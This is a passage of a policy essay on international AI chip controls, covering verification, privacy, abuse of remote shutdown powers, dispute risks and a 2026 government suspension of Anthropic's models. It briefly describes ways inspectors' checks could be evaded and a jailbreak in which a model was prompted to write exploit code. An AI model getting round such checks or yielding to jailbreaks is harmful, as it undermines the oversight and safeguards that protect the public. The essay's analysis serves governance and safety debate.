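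Owners of large data centres could keep them if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual production everywhere else.

That council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and could make new decisions only if both agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body that ran the inspections, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft also allows for devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Under Plan A, by contrast,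 either country could halt the chips without the other's consent.

This draft differs from Plan A most in its limits on research. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They dislike banning research but think a limit on hardware would fail without a ban. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is estimated to have saved about two years of ordinary progress. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence work.

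A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, the other countries could take direct action to disrupt its AI programme. The agreement would end only when alignment research had succeeded for several years and governments had better protections against misuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present race creates more. They call their numerical limits guesses and say there is no political will for such an agreement today.

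Schneider-Joseph's warning about severe controls applies most directly to this draft, since two governments would decide which experiments scientists could run. It also applies to Plan A because of the remote halt. Alexander's claim that chip regulation is routine, by contrast, best fits the American export rules.

### How inspectors would know

Any agreement between rivals depends on verification. Baker, Heim and colleagues (2025) study how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of chips. They sort the methods by whether they rely on security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, or people. They think states could eventually check compliance without exposing each other's secrets, but much of the technology must first be built and tested against determined cheats.

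A security feature inside a chip could reveal roughly where the chip is. A computer at a known location would send the chip a random message, and the chip would sign it with a secret digital key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. But someone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Similar signatures could also allow a chip to be stopped remotely. The chip might run only while it held a permit that expired every few weeks, and if each permit needed signatures from the US and Chinese governments, either government could stop the chip by refusing to sign.

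Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features robust enough to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months. The estimate is from early 2024, and they knew of no significant progress in the following year. New chips would then have to replace old ones, unless engineers could retrofit the old ones, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two years. Nvidia's software can already report the location of its customers' processors, but that doesn't show the method would survive an attack by a government.

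Devices attached to the chips could monitor their power use, their heat and the data flowing between them. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so inspectors could slow the connections between small groups of chips, which would leave inference running but make large-scale training very difficult. They could also ask the operator to declare which programs each chip had run, then repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. Alexander says the equipment Plan A needs would take one to two years to prepare. He wants the plan to succeed and has recommended grants to organisations developing such technology, so his figure may be optimistic.

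Methods that rely on people are the most mature. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two safety inspectors permanently based there. Whistleblowers can reveal sites that no inspector knows about. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But cameras can't show what a processor is calculating, and reporting a secret project is much riskier for a worker in a dictatorship.

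Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, found that with the right preparations, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than problems arms inspectors had already overcome. The nuclear comparison works better for finding chips than for determining what they do, because the same chips can power a permitted chatbot one day and a banned training run the next.

A treaty signed before verification technology was ready would probably have harsher rules. MIRI's draft would require chips to stay switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use. Scher and colleagues expect finer controls to let people use more chips with fewer inspections. Better verification could make chip rules less intrusive for ordinary users, but the same engineering would also make a remote halt more dependable for whoever controlled it.

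The regimes compare as follows, with American law as it stood in early December 2026:

| | US export controls | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Exported chips, and compute rented to companies from restricted countries | Nearly all AI chips, and the size of training runs | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, new chips, and training FLOP |
| Who inspects | The Commerce Department, relying on exporters, data centres and testing laboratories | American and Chinese auditors, in factories and in each other's data centres | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |
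| What the rules ban | Exporting controlled chips, or supplying large rentals to restricted companies, without a licence | AI above the current ceiling, and new open-weight models | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research towards superintelligence |
| Who can switch chips off remotely | Nobody | Either country, once the technology exists | The US-China council, if both members agree |
| Whom the rules restrain | Exporters, foreign data centres and companies from restricted countries | AI companies, chipmakers and data centres, including American and Chinese ones | The same companies, and AI researchers |
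| How long they last | Until Washington changes them | To about 2040, with the ceiling rising on the way | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
| Status | In force, with a tracking bill before Congress | Proposal | Proposal |

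## Work out who would be watched

How many people a government has to watch depends on how many could do the thing it wants to prevent. Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. At least a few of the world's billions of people would want to do it, and the materials would be everywhere, so restricting them wouldn't work. The police would have to catch each person in the act. Bostrom sketched a system that might manage this, in which everyone on Earth would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. He was describing what such a world might need, and he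 recognised that a tyrant could use the same equipment.

Plan A is much milder than this extreme as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of scarce chips, although people who call it a "global panopticon" place it near there. While the chips are scarce, inspectors can watch them and leave most people alone. That would stop working if dangerous AI ever needed so little compute that a home computer was enough. Even while the chips stay scarce, huge numbers of people send their questions, drafts and business plans through them, so inspecting only a few hundred companies could still expose most of the public, depending on what the inspectors were allowed to see.

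### Factories, pharmacies and patients

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that very few people would meet an inspector. Inspectors would check the firms that make, buy and house the chips, and buyers would need further permission to resell them. American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall likewise apply to drug factories and pharmacies. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and the rules have not made the country a police state. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories, because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

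The comparison with drug rules is less reassuring about customers. Alexander himself says pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. He also calls the drug rules extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who fill in extra forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face crippling shortages. The chip rules he lists would not put ordinary AI users in a similar database. But drug regulators track pills to the patient because they care how people use them, and AI regulators might come to want to track AI users for the same reason.

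Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying regulation makes it to work in them. The estimates in his footnote vary widely. His own was 40th to 75th, a chip expert he consulted gave 20th to 95th, and Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, gave 60th to 97th. All of these imply a heavy burden on the industry, but they don't measure the burden on anyone outside it.

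Higher prices would affect outsiders, but probably not by much. Alexander expects the rules to make chips a few per cent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, falling prices would cancel out a 5 per cent increase in about seven weeks. The estimate covers only the cost of inspections and paperwork. A regime that also limited the number of chips could raise prices far more.

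### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop under Plan A. Their chips are poor substitutes for AI chips because they have too little memory and lose too much time exchanging data. Alexander reports that the largest successful "decentralised" training run, spread over many locations, reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. A government might barely manage to organise that, but it could not do so in secret.

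The exemption depends on this gap staying wide. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that models trained across thousands of ordinary computers will remain far behind the leading ones. If AI made the economy grow explosively, people might also own many more devices. Plan A says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might have to cap it and let firms trade permits, require chips that could not train AI, or both. Without explosive growth, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s. He thinks buyers would at worst pay a tax until manufacturers had redesigned their chips.

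The redesign could be more intrusive than the tax. Graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so engineers cannot simply remove the part that does AI. They could make the chip slow at the calculations that training needs, which might also slow some games and scientific software. Or they could make the chip detect training and block it, but then software that the owner did not choose would be checking what the owner's machine was doing. Alexander counts neither as surveillance. Someone who cares about controlling their own computer would probably disagree about the second, even if the chip never sent a report to anyone.

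The rules could affect some home users much earlier, depending on how the law defined an AI chip. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, counted any chip that scored at least 4,000 on the American measure of processing performance and at least 4 per square millimetre of chip area. This was meant to include anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, qualifies because it scores about 5,300, or nearly 9 per square millimetre. The definition was for estimating the world's computing power, and a regulator could exempt gaming cards or restrict only clusters, as MIRI's draft treaty does. That draft's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 48 RTX 4090s. Alexander offers the reassurance that an H100 costs too much to be hiding in an ordinary computer, but a law could also cover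 cheaper chips.

### Uranium and general-purpose chips

Supporters of strict controls often cite uranium, which governments have tracked for decades without watching the public. Schneider-Joseph replies on thedavidsj that this worked because uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure it goes only into power stations without needing to know what anyone does with the electricity.

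AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the dangerous uses run on the same hardware. Schneider-Joseph says there is no known technical way to identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all the others. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its work. Schneider-Joseph says he too hoped for a mechanism that would leave other users alone, and spent many months looking for one before concluding that there probably wasn't one.

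His argument is strongest against rules on how people use AI. Several other things that a government might ban require much less knowledge of users:

| What governments ban | What inspectors need to know | Whose activities they see |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered chips | Where each chip is | Chipmakers, buyers and data centres |
| Training above a limit | Whether the chips are training or running models, and how much work they have done | AI developers and data centres |
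| Running an unapproved model | Which model produced each output | AI developers, and users if inspectors need their prompts to check |
| Dangerous uses of an approved model | What users ask and what the model answers | Everyone who uses AI |

Alexander mostly defends rules like those in the top half of the table, while Schneider-Joseph was looking for a safe way to enforce something closer to the bottom. Rules in the top half are also the easiest to verify. The United Nations advisers say that inspectors can check the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference now, or will be able to soon.

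A ban on all large-scale AI research might need even less digital access than a regime that permitted some of it. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, governments could enforce such a ban with declarations of compute and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms. They would still have to check that data centres running chatbots were not also training new models, and MIRI's version would also put researchers under scrutiny. Even so, a stricter limit on AI would not necessarily let inspectors learn more about the public.

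Distrust between governments, however, can make more detailed monitoring necessary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on how rival states could check each other, predicts that knowing total training FLOP and the split between training and inference will not be enough to catch secret AI development. A state that expected cheating would ask for evidence about individual computations. Enforcing a rule that seemed to belong in a higher row of the table could therefore require the monitoring described in the lower rows.

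### Checking the work without reading it

Some recent designs try to supply that evidence without handing over users' conversations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic rather than publish it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and nobody could later alter the data and still make it match.

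An auditor could then pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a verification facility designed to protect privacy. The facility would check whether the work complied with the agreement. Because the operator could not predict which records the auditor would choose, a small sample would deter much cheating. A separate gateway device would block subtler ways of smuggling out results, such as varying the timing of messages. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. The design still needs testing against a determined opponent.

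MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that separates collecting evidence from judging it. The judging would happen in rooms with no connection to outside networks. MIRI would use an alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, only if the technology matured. These proofs show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. They now take vastly more computing than the work they check, but auditors could make the total manageable by checking only a sample of steps. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the original step, and the auditor demanded a proof for one step in every billion, the proofs would add only 0.1 per cent to the total computing.

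These designs weaken Schneider-Joseph's claim without refuting it. With them, inspectors could plausibly tell training from inference, or confirm that an output came from an approved model, while learning little about the person who asked for it. To tell a student's question about viruses from a terrorist's, however, some person or program has to read the question. A program could do this and alert a human only when it found something alarming, but the software behind Bostrom's freedom tags would work the same way.

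Protecting a company's model is also much easier than protecting a user's conversation. Suppose that engineers could not completely seal the verification room, and a spy could get a thousand bits a second out of it. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>3</sup> bits per second = 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds

to steal, or about 250 years. A conversation of a thousand words would take less than a minute. A system secure enough to satisfy Nvidia's customers or the Chinese government could still fail a dissident.

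The same evidence could serve unannounced purposes. MIRI notes that its system could enforce many kinds of rule, including limits on which models people may run and what they may use them for, and that the records could identify each pass of data through a model. Whether inspectors could learn more than the treaty intended would depend on who held the records, who chose the samples and what left the verification room.

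Governments would also block monitoring where they found it inconvenient. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks there are workable ways to verify many agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A treaty might therefore allow inspection of the data centres that serve the public but not of the AI in an army's drones.

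### What governments could read under Plan A

The most specific privacy objection to Plan A is in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the LessWrong forum in 2026. By its account, Plan A would put nearly all inference in monitored data centres, where optical taps would give governments physical access to the traffic as readable text. If people and companies come to do most of their thinking with AI, a government that could read this traffic could read almost everything. The critic asks readers to imagine a proposal to give the government physical access to every file on their computers.

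Plan A's main protection for consumers is zero data retention, a rule that an AI provider keeps no record of what users ask or receive. In the critic's account, the plan caps this kind of inference at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means that providers would keep records of only some exchanges. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If all three tiers were full, the share with complete protection would be

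100,000 ÷ 100,100,100,000 = 0.000001, or 0.0001 per cent.

Kokotajlo did not dispute these caps when he replied to the critique, although he offered to change them.

The percentage is striking partly because the biggest cap is far above the amount of compute that exists today. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The fully private tier would be about 0.6 per cent of that. The other 99.4 per cent would fit comfortably in the middle tier, so all inference today could have at least some protection. World capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and at that rate it would pass 100 million in about a year and a half and 100 billion in a little over seven years. A fixed private allowance would become a smaller share of the total as capacity grew.

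A small share of the computing could still cover a large share of private conversations. A fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. An H100 running at a tenth of its maximum speed would produce about 5,000 tokens a second, so 100,000 of them would produce about 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> a day. For eight billion people, that is about 5,400 tokens, or 4,000 words, per person, enough for everyone on Earth to have a private chat with a modest AI every day. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would produce only about 40 words per person, and an AI agent that worked for hours on a business plan would use far more than one person's share.

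This supports a narrower version of the critic's complaint that Plan A would reserve full privacy for "comparatively stupid AIs". People could ask a weak model about an illness or a marriage without leaving a record, but they could not rely on the same protection when using the best AI to investigate a minister, run an election campaign or prepare a lawsuit against the state. Those uses probably matter more when judging whether a society is a dystopia in the political sense.

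The critic also doubts that governments would respect even the private tier. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but few to make either country honour zero data retention. Another commenter asked why China would choose Plan A over an otherwise identical plan without the privacy rule. Foreign auditors would have a strong reason to look for secret training runs, but much less reason to find out whether a government was reading its own citizens' messages.

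Kokotajlo accepted that the two governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but replied that this was also true of the other plans. He asked whether the critic knew how to stop governments from being authoritarian. He thought surveillance would be a greater danger without the deal, because under Plan A more companies in more countries would have leading AI, and the public would see much more of how companies trained it and how governments regulated it. He also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private inference and without the ban on open-weight models, so the worst privacy features are not essential to slowing AI. This doesn't solve the problem of weak enforcement, however, since a larger promise of privacy would be just as easy to break.

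### Compared with the access governments already have

Governments can already obtain much of what people tell AI systems. One commenter on the critique asked what difference Plan A would make, since the US government could in theory already monitor conversations with commercial models and with open-weight models on rented servers. Alexander makes a similar point using a case from Canada, where a mass shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the police before the company's leaders decided the threat was not credible or imminent enough. Canada's AI minister then summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should report users. Alexander concludes that the monitoring people fear already happens, and that Plan A's zero data retention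 is one of the few proposals that would reduce it.

He is right that chatbot users have less privacy than many of them think. But a company that reviews alarming accounts and may tell the police is different from a government with its own connection to the cables. Another commenter explained that the US government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect they contain evidence of wrongdoing. Officials could lie about their reasons, but the company might object or tell a court. Direct access to the hardware would let officials bypass the company, which the commenter called "a substantial escalation".

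The size of the escalation depends on details that Plan A's defenders could still settle. If the taps produced only fingerprints and the operator held the text, a government would still have to request the text, and a provider that really kept none could not hand it over. If the taps produced readable text, the government could read it without asking the company. A privacy law forbidding officials to read it would help only as long as they obeyed the law.

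Competition might also protect some people. Under Plan A, companies in several countries would have similar models. A commenter suggested that they would compete on privacy because they could no longer compete on capability. European governments wanting to process state secrets with a European AI would also have reason to audit one another's systems, and the public might benefit from those audits. The critic replied that a choice between American, Chinese and European regulators was little comfort, and expected more from start-ups such as Tinfoil, which sells inference designed for privacy.

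### Open-weight models as a private option

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a provider or a government. Few people do this, because it takes some skill and the best models need expensive hardware. But the critic argues that others benefit too, because a medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on servers it physically controls, and customers without servers can buy inference from a firm that competes on privacy.

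The critic also compares open-weight models with strong encryption. If a reasonable number of people encrypt their messages, a government cannot treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later comes under suspicion can start using it. Similarly, a journalist who has always used an ordinary chatbot might need a private one only after a change of government. The commenter who defended Plan A is unsure how much the option of switching is worth when so few people use it, but agrees that losing it would matter.

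Under Plan A, nobody would search computers for existing models. Its ban on new ones, as Alexander describes it, would leave people with private models that fell further behind every year. The passage of Plan A in an unofficial *Executive summary* recommends only against releasing the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, so weaker new models could still be private. The difference matters most to people who need an AI good enough for serious work but not the best in the world.

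Open-weight models may become scarce even without Plan A. Alexander notes that the latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies will give models away if training costs reach $10 billion. Governments may also ban them over hacking or terrorism. The critic thinks it fairly unlikely that people will still be able to run competitive models at home throughout a rapid acceleration of AI, but sees no reason to stop fighting for it. If that forecast is right, Plan A would take away less privacy than a comparison with today suggests. However, it would rule out running competitive models at home by treaty, and a later government that wanted to allow it again would need its main rival's agreement.

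## Work out who could abuse the controls, and what would stop them

Officials who inspect only a few hundred companies can still gain power over everyone who depends on those companies. An official who wanted to ruin a critic's cloud business could delay its application to resell chips, or keep finding fault at the security inspections that Astral Codex Ten lists among Plan A's rules. Any licensing system allows this, including those for bars and television stations. The remote halt allows larger abuses. A president could threaten to shut down an opponent's company, one country could blackmail another, or the governments in charge could agree to keep the best AI for themselves.

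### Catching cheats and restraining officials

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that Plan A's verification system could detect a country breaking the deal but was not designed to prevent a state from abusing its powers. The AI Futures Project quotes his criticism at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. For example, inspectors might notice that the United States was secretly training a banned model, but nobody would be looking for officials who used the same equipment to read a senator's messages. Krier adds that states committed the horrors of the past more often than companies did, so moving power from AI companies to governments seems to him a poor way to address the concentration of power.

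The AI Futures Project replies that governments already hold comparable powers. Officials can see what happens in data centres if they want to, and a president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to stop it from selling a model. The project also argues that published research spreads knowledge, and that monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see today. It adds that anyone could check the evidence when regulators banned a training method.

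Publication would reveal more about how companies train AI than about how governments use it. Outsiders could study the training code for signs of a hidden loyalty, but a member of the project's team acknowledged in the discussion below the reply that most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AI systems could fully audit. Several readers thought an auditor would learn more from the finished model's parameters. None of this material would show whose conversations a security service had read, or why one company's licence was taking a year.

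Krier also doubts Plan A's expectation that the public in China could see what regulators were doing and why. Plan A also claims that power would not concentrate in China by default. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this makes sense only if power means control of the world's most advanced technology, because AI could still strengthen the Party's hold at home.

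One reader also objected to the project's claim about existing powers, pointing out that a president who exercises them uses up a great deal of political capital and may lose in court. The team member conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly. How much more involved a government would become depends on what it can already do.

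### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber-defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

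The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

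The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Neither the regulation nor the statute clearly establishes that a company exports a model when the model answers a foreigner's question. The user never receives the model's parameters, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein thought Commerce plausibly had the authority, but he called the letter "standardless" and asked Congress to write a proper process. He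 noted that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and ordinary users regained Fable the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

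Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, but the company made them while it depended on officials' goodwill.

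The case supports much of what the AI Futures Project says about existing powers. One department took two leading models offline within hours, without new legislation or any control over chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no review. The president has a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they failed to follow it, which makes the scheme less voluntary.

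The episode also raised suspicions of favouritism. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it, because the government had received a specific report about Fable.

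But several things limited the government's power. Anthropic announced the order the same day, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, a legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and members of both parties questioned Kessler. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic could also have refused to comply and risked the penalties. With a remote halt, officials could stop every model on the chips without the company's cooperation and before a judge had heard of the case. So existing powers are about as fast as Plan A's, but easier to resist.

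### Disputes between the governments in charge

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each wreck the other's AI industry. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could reach them. A country that caught the other cheating could halt its chips remotely and destroy its data centres, but would expect the other to do the same in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

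The LessWrong critique *AI 2040* objects that the deal has no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban covering both countries. The critic says agreements normally exist to limit this kind of contest, as the World Trade Organization's system for trade disputes is supposed to do. A procedure may also be hard to add, because Beijing would tend to reject any tie-breaker that suited Washington.

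If no procedure governs the power to destroy compute, a leader could more easily use it for some other purpose. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might start the mutual destruction of compute because it expected to lose less. An unstable president might start it for no good reason. Experts may disagree for months about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can show whether a country has launched missiles.

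Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if offered one. He thought even the loose version was better than no deal. That may be true, but the gap remains. The two countries could fill part of it without accepting a foreign judge by agreeing on a sequence of steps, such as formal notice, a joint inspection and a halt to the disputed project alone. Either country could act against the other's remaining chips only after these steps had failed, which would take days or weeks.

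Tom Davidson, one of the authors of *AI-enabled coups*, fears that days could be too long. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that Plan A would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 while the world went on adding chips. The stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If one that would have lasted a year began after the deal collapsed, it would take

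365 days ÷ 5<sup>2</sup> = about 15 days in 2033, or 365 days ÷ 5<sup>4</sup> = about 14 hours in 2040.

Davidson therefore compares the extra chips to dry tinder inside a city with a fire at its gates. The banned algorithms would add to the danger, because companies would have published them and a cheat could use them at once. The exact speeds depend on a rough estimate. Plan A's growing stock of chips might make an intelligence explosion possible, so people who think a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent one have the most reason to worry.

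Davidson is most concerned that nobody would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would also deter a country from striking a cheat's data centres, because it would then lose its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give software a power that the critics don't trust presidents with.

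The critic worries that leaders would use the threat too readily, while Davidson worries that they wouldn't use it at all. Both could be right, because a reckless leader might act on a false alarm and a cautious one might hesitate over a real violation.

Davidson also thinks Plan A would strengthen China. By 2040, on the project's figures, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's working AI compute and China 20 per cent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, in the same ratio as before the deal. If the two countries destroyed all their other chips, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, though China would keep the published algorithms and its advances in chipmaking. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. His work on coups describes how an American president might become one too, so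 preserving the American lead would reduce one danger but could increase the other.

Davidson would rather begin by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. This leaves less for a cheat to exploit, and governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them. The disadvantages are that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. He is still sympathetic to Plan A, because he believes it would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raised the chance of Chinese dominance.

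### The same plan without the safeguards

Two governments could keep their promises to each other but break their promises to everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong critique, apparently the forum user Thane, argues more generally that every plan for avoiding an AI catastrophe without concentrating power has a nearly identical version that gives more power to the people carrying it out, who would rationally prefer it. Plan A without zero data retention is one example. The commenter concludes that only Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, could avoid concentrating power, unless an alert public insisted on the better version of another plan. The commenter is very pessimistic about that.

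Kokotajlo replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less dangerous than one global dictator. He hoped that transparency would help keep those countries democratic by making it harder for a president to seize power with AI. He agreed that advanced AI tends to concentrate power, and thought Plan A did about as well as any available plan, except perhaps Plan S. The critic doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would not want them to outvote it.

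Thane's argument goes too far if it means that officials always get the version they prefer. Any constitution could lose its independent courts and stay otherwise nearly identical, and many governments would like that, but judges, legislators and opposition parties would lose out and can often prevent it. A safeguard is therefore more likely to last if removing it would hurt somebody powerful. Each country would defend the limits on the other's training runs, but neither has the same reason to defend the privacy of the other's citizens.

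The AI Futures Project's answer to Krier has a similar weakness. It relies heavily on all research being published, yet a team member told readers that Plan A could work with more limited transparency. Governments could then drop the main protection against abuse and still have a working deal.

Under a shutdown, the two governments might also be tempted to ban advanced AI for everyone else while each keeps a secret laboratory. This would be easier to detect than a privacy breach, since a large training run needs a hall full of working chips and each government would want to catch the other cheating. If the ban held, any AI available to abuse would also be less powerful. According to thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI also prefers Plan S, but for a different reason, which is that he thinks people who work with AI systems on alignment are likely to reach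 the wrong answers. The AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A while it was being written, criticises its format, which he calls an optimistic forecast. He says readers can't easily tell which parts are recommendations and which are there for realism. This makes it hard to know whether the governments' wise use of their powers is a prediction or merely a hope. A published supplement is meant to separate the recommendations from the parts included for realism, and thezvi replies that any scenario has to pick one path out of many.

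Ngo's point about domestic politics matters more for the risk of abuse. He thinks leaders in both countries will fear AI's effect on the balance of power at home at least as much as they fear each other. He also thinks an international agreement would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation, and that leaders could use one imposed from the top to consolidate their own power. The usual reply is that Washington already sees AI as a race with China and would dismiss a plan that ignored this. A government could accept both points by passing domestic law before signing the treaty. The suspension of Fable shows what can happen without such a law.

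### Controls adopted while democracy is declining

Schneider-Joseph thinks severe chip controls are more dangerous now because democracies are backsliding. Chip controls this severe have never existed, so no one can test this directly. The closest evidence comes from emergency powers, which also let a leader act quickly against a serious threat with fewer of the usual checks.

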